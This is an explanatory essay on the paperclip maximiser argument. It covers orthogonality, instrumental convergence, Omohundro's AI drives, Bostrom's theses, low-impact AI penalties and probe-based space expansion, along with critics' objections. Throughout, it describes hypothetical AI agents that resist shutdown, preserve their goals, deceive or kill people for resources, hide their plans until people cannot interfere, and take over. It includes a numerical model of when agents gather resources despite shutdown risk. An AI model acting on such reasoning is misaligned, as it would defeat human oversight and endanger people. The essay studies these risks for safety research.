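# The Paperclip Maximiser and Research Toward General AI: The Argument and Its Critics

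## 2003: the paperclip scenario and the ideas it rests on

The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from 2003, is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It is far better than people at science, engineering and planning. It builds paperclip factories, looks for ways to build more, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot make paperclips while it is off. People and everything they own are made of matter that could be turned into paperclips, so the AI converts them, then the rest of the Earth, and then whatever else it can reach in space.

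Researchers who study how advanced AI could go badly wrong have used the paperclip example for more than twenty years. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a volunteer-edited encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build a machine for this purpose and because, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, they stir no feelings. The example stands for arbitrary goals in general. The argument is that more resources help with almost any goal, so research toward general, goal-pursuing AI raises the chance that a machine with a goal nobody would endorse ends up controlling the Earth and a good deal of space beyond it.

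### The argument step by step

1. Research produces general agents, AI systems that can plan and act toward goals across most kinds of task.
2. The final goals of such agents may be arbitrary, in the sense that they need not resemble anything people value.
3. Most goals reward more resources. Whatever the agent wants, it can get more of it, or get it more surely, with more matter, energy and computing power.
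4. Such an agent outcompetes humans, who can neither stop it nor correct it.
5. It expands beyond Earth and puts the matter it finds there to the same use.

The conclusion needs all five steps, and any one of them can be false while the other four are true. It is therefore never more probable than the least probable step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity, used the same structure to challenge a sceptic, the economist Bryan Caplan. He gave Caplan a numbered list of statements and asked which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) answered point by point. On the first item, roughly step 2 above, he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the item too full of jargon to judge. His complaint was fair, because nobody can say which step to doubt until the terms have plain meanings.

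Capability research is work on making AI systems able to do more, as opposed to work on what they aim at. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest by some measure, as a satnav searches for the route with the shortest driving time. A general agent can handle many kinds of task, like a personal assistant who can book flights, dispute a bank charge and find a plumber. Step 1 fails if research stalls before producing a general agent, or if the people who fund it prefer narrow systems like the satnav. The medium term here means the years or decades between present research and the first AI systems that could override human decisions.

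A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. Somebody who plays the piano alone, with no audience or exam to prepare for, probably has playing as a final goal. Step 2 relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. A strong chess player can use her skill to beat her nephew or to lose to him convincingly, and losing convincingly takes no less skill. The thesis is only about what is possible, and step 2 needs somewhat more than that. If designers could dependably give their systems decent goals, a brilliant machine with a foolish goal would still be possible, but nobody would ever encounter one.

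An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal, like the pianist's thick walls. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. People would like a pay rise whether they are saving for a wedding, a boat or medical school. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. A sixteen-year-old who doesn't know what to become does this by picking the school subjects that keep the most careers open. Yudkowsky described the consequence for humans in the list that Caplan answered. The paperclip maximiser does not hate anybody, but human bodies contain atoms that it could use, so leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, the economist's term for the value of what one gives up.

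The example makes step 3 look easier than it is. Paperclips are physical objects, so more matter means more paperclips, and no quantity completes the goal of making "as many as possible". Many other goals are more limited. A machine designed to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees could use a backup generator and perhaps a guard, but it is not obvious how the matter in Jupiter would help. The paperclip example alone cannot settle whether the pull toward resources extends to goals of that sort. That question belongs to the more general arguments that followed between 2007 and 2014.

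*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that made the example known, already outlines steps 4 and 5. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at nearly everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it could only play chess. Nor does a corporation, because its parts are too loosely connected to count as one intellect. Bostrom thought that the first real superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival. It might arrive within days of human-level AI, since an AI could improve its own source code. It could easily copy itself onto any available hardware, and it could kill its opponents, persuade them or block them. Even if its keepers let it communicate only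 by text, it might persuade them to release it. For that last claim Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment of 2002, a role-play over text chat in which Yudkowsky himself played the AI, so the evidence was thin, and Bostrom called it preliminary.

Step 4 fails if progress is slow enough for people to correct each version as it comes, or if many AI systems of similar strength keep one another in check. It does not strictly require a sudden leap, since the Alignment Forum editors also describe a society where machines already do most of the work and the first AI of borderline generality takes over the rest by some fairly narrow trick.

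On step 5, Bostrom listed self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies he expected a superintelligence to develop quickly. These spacecraft would travel to other stars and build copies of themselves from local material. He offered no calculation. An agent could take over Earth but be unable to reach other stars, or decide that the trip wasn't worthwhile. The argument would then describe the end of humanity without the expansion into space.

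### Where the example came from

Two ideas in the scenario predate the paperclip example. One is a machine that improves itself until nobody can match it, and the other is a machine that consumes a planet in pursuit of a goal that looks harmless.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the first in a 1965 article. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Popular accounts such as Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein’s paperclips* trace the idea back to Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, although Good's argument doesn't depend on the machine resenting its maker, as Frankenstein's creature does. Good called such a machine the last invention that people would ever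 need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom used the phrase almost unchanged in 2003, without listing Good among his references, and devoted much of his paper to Good's condition.

The example of a harmless goal goes back to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report his suggestion that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, might take over all the resources of the Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. Minsky's machine illustrates step 3 more clearly than the paperclip maximiser does, because its goal has no physical content and it takes those resources purely as a means.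 It is a weaker example in that a proof can be finished. Once the machine had found the proof and was sure of it, it would have no further use for the supercomputers, though it might already have damaged the planet beyond repair.

The earliest known mention of a paperclip-making AI is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts of radical technology discussed the future. Replying in a thread titled "who cares if humanity is doomed", he wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea.

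Bostrom presented his paper that summer at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany. He mentions paperclips in it twice. The first mention comes in a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could have a sole goal that is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Later, when discussing risks, he imagines that a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The other bad outcomes he lists include a superintelligence that serves only its creators and a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to people now but has irreversibly lost something essential to a good human life.

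Bostrom expected resistance because an agent judges every option, including a change to its top goal, by how it affects its current top goal. An agent whose top goal is X would therefore refuse to become one that wants Y, since that agent would do less for X. Bostrom meant this as good news, because a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal too. He applied the argument only to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal. He doubted that humans have one, and recommended that people build superintelligence with one.

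It is unclear who thought of the paperclips first. People write conference papers months before they present them, so Bostrom may have drafted his before or after the March message. The two men also knew each other's work, and Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips. The encyclopaedia entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list message alone.

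### A wrong instruction or a goal that nobody chose

During those revisions, the editors also changed the example's name and its moral. The change of moral matters much more than who came up with the example first.

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the programmers mistakenly give the machine a misspecified goal, meaning one that the designers wrote down or rewarded but that differs from what they wanted. For example, if a call centre manager wants satisfied customers but pays a bonus for short calls, her staff will hang up on people to earn it. The most familiar retelling of the paperclip story also involves a misspecified goal: an AI that manages a factory is told to maximise paperclip production. That version comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the factory manager does not appear in the 2003 paper.

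Yudkowsky later said that he had meant something else. In his account, the builders were aiming at some other, presumably sensible goal, but training gave the machine a mislearned goal, one that nobody had chosen. A boy whose teacher praises him for correct sums may learn to want correct sums, or he may learn to want the teacher's approval. If he wants approval, his exercise book will look the same until a substitute takes the class and he stops working. The teacher praised the right answers throughout, so a stricter rule about when to praise would not have helped.

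In Yudkowsky's version, the machine's goal looks random from a human point of view, and the things that best satisfy it happen to be tiny molecular structures shaped a little like paperclips. A simple model shows why they would be tiny. Suppose that the machine's score adds up over objects, that each object of a given kind has mass *m* and scores *v*, and that the machine controls a total mass *M*. If it turns all of that mass into one kind of object, it gets *M/m* objects and a score of *vM/m*. Since *M* is the same whatever the machine builds, it does best with the kind of object that has the highest *v/m*, or score per gram. If a structure weighing a trillionth of a gram scores as much as a one-gram object, the same matter yields a trillion times the score. The machine therefore looks for the smallest thing that still counts and fills everything with copies of it. The Alignment Forum entry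 now uses the name "squiggle maximiser" so that readers don't picture office supplies.

The derivation assumes that the ten-billionth squiggle adds as much to the score as the first. A goal that rewarded variety, or that was met once a set number had been made, would not lead to a universe of identical squiggles. The more general worry, that the best state of the world by the machine's measure is nearly worthless by ours, does not depend on this assumption.

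It is unclear how far the early texts support Yudkowsky's later account. The message of March 2003 is too brief to settle the question. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to another mailing list called SL4, Yudkowsky (2004) replied to Keith Henson, a member who had suggested that a machine turning everything into paperclips might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch to plastic, start making report covers, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky asked why any of this would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips, and added that people who want something besides paperclips should not build a paperclip optimiser. That sounds like advice to somebody who picks the goal, which fits the first reading at least as well as the second. Neither message mentions squiggles. The LessWrong editors seem to have noticed the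 difficulty, since they first stated the intended lesson as a fact but in a later revision wrote only that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it.

Even if the squiggles are an afterthought, they illustrate a different fault from a misspecified goal, and it needs a different remedy. Careful wording could in principle fix a misspecified goal. The programmers can add what they left out, limit the number of paperclips, or follow a proposal in Bostrom's paper and avoid spelling out the goal at all. He suggested asking the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge the possible outcomes if they had thought about them for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. It could then work out the real intention behind a clumsy request. This may be very hard to get right, as the false utopia suggests, but when the fault is in the instruction, improving the instruction improves the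 result.

None of this addresses a mislearned goal. Developers train present-day AI systems by adjusting them repeatedly until their behaviour scores well. The wording of the task determines which behaviour scores well, but not which of the many possible inner goals produces it. A system that wanted squiggles could score perfectly for as long as good scores were the way to get squiggles, or for as long as it had no chance to make any. Bostrom's proposal does not help either, because it assumes a machine that wants to carry out the intention once it has worked out what that intention is. To fix this, developers would have to see which goals a system has learned, or control how training forms them.

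The most common reply to the story is that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine such an order, and that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand that the order was not meant literally. This reply has some force on the reading in which the order is badly worded, at least if the designers have managed to make the machine pursue what they meant. But it has none on the reading in which the machine understands what they meant and has a different goal, like the mind in Yudkowsky's answer to Henson.

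## 2007–2014: why almost any goal seems to call for more resources

Step 3 of the argument is that more resources would help a machine achieve most goals. A machine threatens the rest of the Solar System only if this is true, however it got its goal. The paperclip example alone could not show this. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave a general argument for it in 2007 and 2008, and Bostrom restated that argument more carefully in 2012.

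### A chess robot and its drives

In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He predicted that, unless its designers took great care, it would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anybody's safety. He called these tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His list varied slightly between texts, and an earlier manuscript (Omohundro, 2007) includes efficiency and creativity alongside self-preservation and acquiring resources. The reasoning is the same for each drive. If something would help a system achieve its goal, the system has a reason to get it.

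Self-improvement comes first in the 2008 paper. If the robot spends a week making its search for good moves ten per cent faster, it makes up the lost time after ten weeks and gains time from then on. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by locking a system out of its own code. He thought a powerful enough system would treat the lock as a problem to solve, and might build a second machine to run the changes it could not make in itself. But a careless change could alter the goal along with the algorithm, and the damage would last as long as the gain in speed. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write out their goals in a form that later versions could not misread.

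The form he had in mind is a utility function, the economists' term for a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent maximises expected utility if it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Omohundro called agents that do this rational and argued that others waste their resources. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for each move and, after three moves, be back where she started with less money. According to a theorem from the foundations of economics, every agent whose choices fit no utility function is vulnerable to such losses. Markets and natural selection correct only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting. A system that can inspect its own design can look for all its weaknesses in advance,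 and Omohundro thought it would remove them wherever the repair took few enough resources.

This is the weakest part of his case. In *AI prediction case study 5*, written for a conference in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted the theorem but denied that it puts much pressure on a real agent. People do not maximise expected utility, yet although they buy the odd extended warranty, they rarely lose money to the same trick again and again. An AI with similar good sense would lose only small amounts, and only an agent that was already a maximiser would find small losses intolerable. The AI might also have a good reason not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything that its utility function leaves out for the slightest gain in what the function includes. An agent that could not yet list everything it cared about would be taking a serious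 risk by becoming one.

The same three authors noticed a further problem. Any sequence of choices maximises some utility function if the function is odd enough, so calling an agent a maximiser predicts nothing unless we also assume that its goals are fairly simple. They judged it nearly certain that an AI with an ordinary goal *could* develop Omohundro's drives. But they thought he had not defended the assumptions needed to show that AIs in general very likely *would* develop them. That seems a fair verdict, although the part about resources requires only an agent that compares plans and usually picks the one that does more for its goal, not a perfectly rational one.

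Omohundro argued, as Bostrom had in 2003, that an agent would try to preserve its goal. His chess robot would refuse to take up draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. He allowed three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored utility function, or the function might take up so much memory that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile. In the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a real desire for revenge, even at great loss to itself, and then show an opponent its code to deter it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that a defeated system might accept a partial change of goals to avoid destruction.

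Like the paperclip maximiser, the chess robot has a reason to protect itself, because it can't win games if it is unplugged. If it expects the engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop her permanently, and nothing in a goal that is only about chess counts against killing her. It also has reasons to keep copies of itself in distant places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.

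The resource drive rests on the claim that space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost any goal. The chess robot could use more computers, and more money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro pointed out that it benefits from getting resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from others. Most resources are in outer space, so the robot has a reason to explore it and to reach each region first. If somebody else already owns what the robot needs, it can trade, deceive, steal or kill to get it, and it will choose whichever uses the fewest resources.

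Omohundro also expected a rational system to divide its resources so that one more joule or one more hour would be equally useful wherever it was used. That principle works against unlimited acquisition, since the robot could have played chess during an hour it spent acquiring computers. The drives are also defined as defaults that designers can override, and Omohundro recommended giving machines cooperative goals and making them subject to laws. A few goals even discourage acquiring resources, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few as possible.

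### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated orthogonality from instrumental convergence, two claims that the paperclip story combines. He stated orthogonality cautiously, as true "more or less" and "in principle". For convergence, he argued that because certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers later attacked this inference from what would be useful to agents to what they are likely to do.

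Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. He argued that a search for the best plan can serve any purpose, so the search does not determine the purpose. A natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths, and that knowing them would change what it wanted. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom welcomed Hume's support but did not rely on it. He argued that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a very capable planner might never acquire them.

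He treated a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit the same way. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and thought him irrational. The man may be irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning, and a machine that combined such skill with equally strange values could be just as powerful as one with better values.

Bostrom hedged the orthogonality thesis in several places. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Elsewhere in the paper, he claimed that simple goals, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build than humanlike ones. The thesis does not depend on this claim, because it concerns only what is possible. The claim is plausible when programmers write the goal by hand, but much less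 obvious for systems that learn from human writing.

Bostrom listed five convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults file a tax return because doing so serves their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

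Bostrom also attached conditions that popular retellings tend to leave out. Survival helps an agent only if its goal extends into the future and its own presence makes success more likely. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy so long as something with the same goal continues. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of a trading partner, and people sometimes knowingly choose such changes, as when someone indifferent to children decides to have one and expects to love it. Greater intelligence is not always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its own brain. Unlike Omohundro, Bostrom saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency that a clever bookmaker could exploit, since an agent that never meets the bookmaker loses nothing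 by keeping them.

Bostrom was bolder about resources. He argued that even an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region could use matter from the rest of the universe. It could turn that matter into computers that work out how to run the region better, and into defences around it. The machine that keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees might use Jupiter for better forecasts of equipment failure and a shield against asteroids. These benefits shrink quickly as the agent adds more computers and shields, but so may the effort of adding them. Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, launching the first one takes most of the effort of expanding, and after that even a tiny benefit may justify continuing.

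This reasoning applies to what Bostrom called a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide on its own what happens everywhere. He conceded that an agent may do better to leave space alone if spaceflight takes too many resources, that a latecomer may find everything already taken, and that nobody understood how superintelligences would behave if they suspected that others existed. He also saw that convergence could make an AI look friendly. If helping people is the best way to obtain resources, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will help people, but it will stop once it expects to calculate more digits by getting rid of them.

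### Three agents with ten years each

Some invented numbers show what the convergence thesis predicts and when the prediction fails. Suppose one agent wants paperclips, another wants digits of pi, and a third wants a proof of a particular theorem. With their present equipment, the paperclip agent makes a million clips a year, the pi agent calculates a trillion digits a year, and the theorem agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of finding the proof. Each agent has ten years, and can either start work at once or spend the first two years gathering resources. Gathering gives an agent ten times the equipment but carries a 20 per cent risk that people notice and shut the agent down before it has achieved anything.

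The paperclip agent makes 10 million clips if it starts at once. If it gathers resources first, it has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the stage where it can make 10 million a year for the remaining eight years, so its expected output is 0.8 × 10 × 8 = 64 million clips. The pi example assumes that ten times the equipment raises output only eightfold, because later digits take more work than earlier ones. The pi agent's expected output is still 0.8 × 8 × 8, or about 51 trillion digits, compared with 10 trillion if it starts at once.

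The theorem agent needs only one proof, so it considers only the chance of finding one. If it starts at once, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. If it gathers resources first, it can do eighty years' worth of searching in eight years, which would raise the chance to 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or 98 per cent, but the risk of shutdown lowers this to 79 per cent. All three agents therefore seek resources, even though their goals have nothing in common.

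Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results, with the figure for starting at once before the figure for gathering first.

| Situation | Paperclips (millions) | Digits of pi (trillions) | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 / 64 | 10 / 51 | 40% / 79% |
| Deadline of two years and three months | 2.25 / 2 | 2.25 / 1.6 | 11% / 10% |
| 70% risk of shutdown | 10 / 24 | 10 / 19 | 40% / 30% |
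| 90% risk of shutdown | 10 / 8 | 10 / 6.4 | 40% / 10% |
| Ten times the equipment from the start | 100 / 640 | 80 / 410 | 99.4% / 80% |

With the short deadline, every agent starts work at once, because three months is too little time to use the new equipment. A 90 per cent risk of shutdown has the same effect. At 70 per cent, the paperclip agent gathers resources first, while the theorem agent starts work at once. The paperclip agent will gather until the risk reaches 87.5 per cent, because success would give it eight times as many clips. The theorem agent can at best raise its chance of success from 40 per cent to nearly 100, so it stops gathering when the risk reaches about 59 per cent.

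The agents differ further in the last row. An agent that is 99.4 per cent sure of its proof would gain little by gathering more resources and stands to lose a fifth of its prospects. The paperclip agent never has enough in this sense. It stops gathering only when little remains to gather, which on these numbers happens when it controls about 64 per cent of everything it could ever get.

The example is greatly simplified, since the agents cannot gather resources and work at the same time, and the only danger is shutdown. Gathering can also be peaceful, as when a company borrows money to build a second factory. Still, the table shows why the thesis applies more strongly to a superintelligence than to a weak system. A weak system that tries to seize a data centre will probably get caught. As an agent becomes more capable, it gathers resources faster and at less risk. Once the risk drops below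 about 0.6 per cent, even the well-equipped theorem agent gathers first.

### Making sure of thirty-two paperclips

Giving the agent a smaller goal may not solve the problem, because it could keep working after reaching that goal. Bostrom considered an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still has a small doubt about whether it counted correctly and whether they all meet the specification. Each check reduces the doubt by less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

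In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied the same argument to an order for exactly one million paperclips. The machine can never completely rule out that it hallucinated making them or that its memories are false, so it keeps building equipment to make sure. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, repeats the point with ten paperclips. It uses Bostrom's term "infrastructure profusion" for the result, in which an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, leaving people worse off.

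Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with its 32 clips, and that every check halves the remaining doubt. After ten checks the doubt is about one in 100,000. The eleventh check halves it again, and every later check also removes some doubt. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips places no value on electricity, time or human lives, so it has nothing to weigh against the gain. Now suppose instead that the agent loses one millionth of the value of success with each check. It stops after thirteen checks, because it would lose more than it gained from a fourteenth.

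Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on there being no downside, and his wording allows for this. Risk is also a downside. If the agent is 99.999 per cent sure of its clips, and taking over the world to check them properly would bring a 0.1 per cent chance that angry people melt them down first, the takeover lowers its chance of success. Taking over makes sense only if people are more of a danger to the clips when left alone than when provoked. That could be true for a superintelligence, but the goal of making a fixed number of clips does not establish it.

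Designers might also tell the agent to stop once it is 95 per cent sure it has made 32 paperclips. It would then have no reason to go on checking, but it would also have no reason to choose a modest plan, because covering the planet with factories would meet the 95 per cent threshold too. The agent's behaviour would therefore depend on how it searches for plans and which acceptable one it finds first.

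### Goals with a penalty for side effects

If a missing cost is what makes modest goals dangerous, designers could try to build one in. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed to do this without listing everything that people value. Their AI maximises

*U = u − μR*

where *u* is the ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, *R* measures how much the AI changes the world, and *μ* is a number that sets how heavily change counts against it. They put an upper limit on *u* and made sure that the AI could get close to that limit without much trouble, so that no quantity of paperclips could pay for a large impact.

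*R* is hard to define. Every action changes something, even if only the positions of air molecules, and small changes grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that swings a close election through its choice of breakfast for one voter, and they do not want such an accident to count as high impact. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, they send the starting signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. They describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices in Shanghai. In one version, *R* is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the Earth would find it very hard to leave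 them all unchanged.

Other versions of *R* measure how much evidence an observer decades later would need to tell that the AI had ever run, or how much its existence affects any of a large collection of goals people might have.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged the problems, one of which concerns *μ*. The designers could start with a huge value, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. This works if useful behaviour appears before dangerous behaviour. Suppose that a modest plan scores *u* = 0.9 with *R* = 0.01, while a takeover scores *u* = 1 with *R* = 0.5. The modest plan beats doing nothing once *μ* falls below 90, and the takeover beats the modest plan only below about 0.2, so the AI prefers the modest plan across a wide range of values.

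But news that an advanced AI had done anything might change economic policy and the future of AI research, which would raise the modest plan's *R* to, say, 0.4. If the AI also found a way to take over that disturbed few of the measured facts, with an *R* of 0.42, lowering *μ* to about 2.4 would take it straight from doing nothing to taking over, with no safe setting in between.

A low-impact AI is also of little use for large tasks. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested a way round this, in which two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other was never switched on. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can count its own answer as harmless, but together the two answers save the Earth. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running. Armstrong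 and Levinstein also worried that an AI able to rewrite itself might alter the part that calculates *R*, and that many low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They could patch some of these faults, but they observed that people tend to stop patching when they run out of objections, which doesn't show that the AI is safe.

The proposal shows that a goal that gives a machine little reason to acquire resources is conceivable, so "any goal" is too strong, and whether "almost any goal" is accurate depends on which goals one counts. It is much weaker evidence about the machines developers will build. A penalty term restrains a machine only if training has made the penalty part of its goal, and training that gives a machine the wrong goal may also fail to give it the penalty.

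### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, restates the older argument so that it applies to machines that nobody programs by hand. The superintelligence it describes cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things" rather than a single goal. Like the paperclip maximiser, it is indifferent to people, and happy, free human beings are not the best way to satisfy any of the things it cares about.

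Yudkowsky and Soares give more attention to rivals than Omohundro or Bostrom did. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, and the first would then have to share the universe or fight for it. The first machine therefore faces a deadline outside its control, which may push it to act before it is ready. In the three-agent example, a deadline made agents stop gathering resources and start work. This deadline instead encourages the machine to gather resources sooner, because those available today may belong to somebody else tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the machine to prefer quick, reliable plans that leave few decisions to anyone else, and to hide what it is doing until people can no longer interfere. They do not think a balance among several superintelligences would help humans, since a coalition's existing members would not want to divide the resources again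 with newcomers.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave out Omohundro's argument from exploitable preferences, and their restatement is better without it. They also drop most of Bostrom's conditions, including his remarks on agents that would lose more than they gained by expanding. They keep only a phrase about preferences that "aren't fundamentally satiable" and the word "almost", which they insist on because they agree that a superintelligence that cares about people is possible.

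The switch from one goal to many helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case more than they say. If each preference has a 1 per cent chance of being impossible to satisfy fully, an agent with a single preference will probably be content with a limited share of the universe. With a hundred independent preferences, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and with ten thousand it is practically certain. One such preference is enough to give the agent a use for every spare galaxy. But by the same arithmetic, an agent with more preferences is more likely to have one for leaving people alone, and even a weak preference of that kind might be satisfied, because it would take up little of what the agent owns. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that an AI trained by current methods would not end up with a preference that keeps people alive and free. Instrumental convergence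 cannot support that confidence, because it describes how agents pursue their final goals, not which final goals they have.

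## 2003–2021: how much of the universe an optimiser could reach

If cosmologists are right about how space expands, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach more than about 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. A paperclip maximiser therefore could not fill the universe, as it does in popular versions of the story. But that 5 per cent amounts to some 20 billion galaxies, and starting the journey to many of them might take surprisingly little time and energy.

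### Six hours of sunlight

Bostrom listed self-copying probes among the inventions of a superintelligence but gave no figures. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculated how hard it would be to send something to every reachable galaxy. The paper was about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no trace of aliens although aliens could have arisen in so many places. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, and that machines can do any task that is possible. Nature already has small things that copy themselves, such as an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their plan for reaching the galaxies has five stages.

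1. Build a replicator, a device that can land on an asteroid and use the rock and sunlight there to make copies of itself and larger machines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a mass of 30 grams, including the AI that controls it.
2. Take Mercury apart to make solar collectors. One square kilometre of panels powers the first mining. The mined material becomes collectors in orbit around the Sun, which beam back power for faster mining. The calculation assumes that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight as useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, that each batch takes five years to process, and that half of Mercury is suitable. Growth is exponential, so the planet is gone in 31 years, and most of it goes in the last four.
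3. Launch the probes from fixed electromagnetic guns or with lasers, so that they carry no fuel for speeding up. Half of the energy is lost. Each probe heads straight for its own galaxy, because a longer journey takes more time but hardly any more energy.
4. Send spares. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so 40 probes go to each galaxy. At the lower speeds, two are enough.
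5. Brake with a rocket on arrival, build new collectors, and send probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

The results depend on the launch speed. The last column shows how long the collectors would need to gather the Sun's entire output.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Farthest galaxy, at today's distance | Galaxies reached | Sunlight needed |
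|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Nobody has built a 30-gram replicator or knows how to. Armstrong and Sandberg also considered a 500-tonne replicator based on a cautious design from 1980. With that replicator, the six hours become 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

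They thought their assumptions about rockets and dust were the weakest. Braking is sensitive to the type of rocket. To stop a 30-gram replicator from 99 per cent of light speed by nuclear fission, the probe would need a launch mass greater than Jupiter's. They also warned that ten times as many large dust grains would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. But their own formula implies that the difficulty would depend on how far beyond it a galaxy lies, because the number of probes needed per galaxy grows exponentially with distance times dust density. With that much dust, the farthest galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes each, but a galaxy at a tenth of that distance would need only about 30.

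The plan also assumes that a whole civilisation wants the same thing. Armstrong and Sandberg considered this unlikely for humans, but a paperclip maximiser has a single goal by definition.

### Why most galaxies are out of reach

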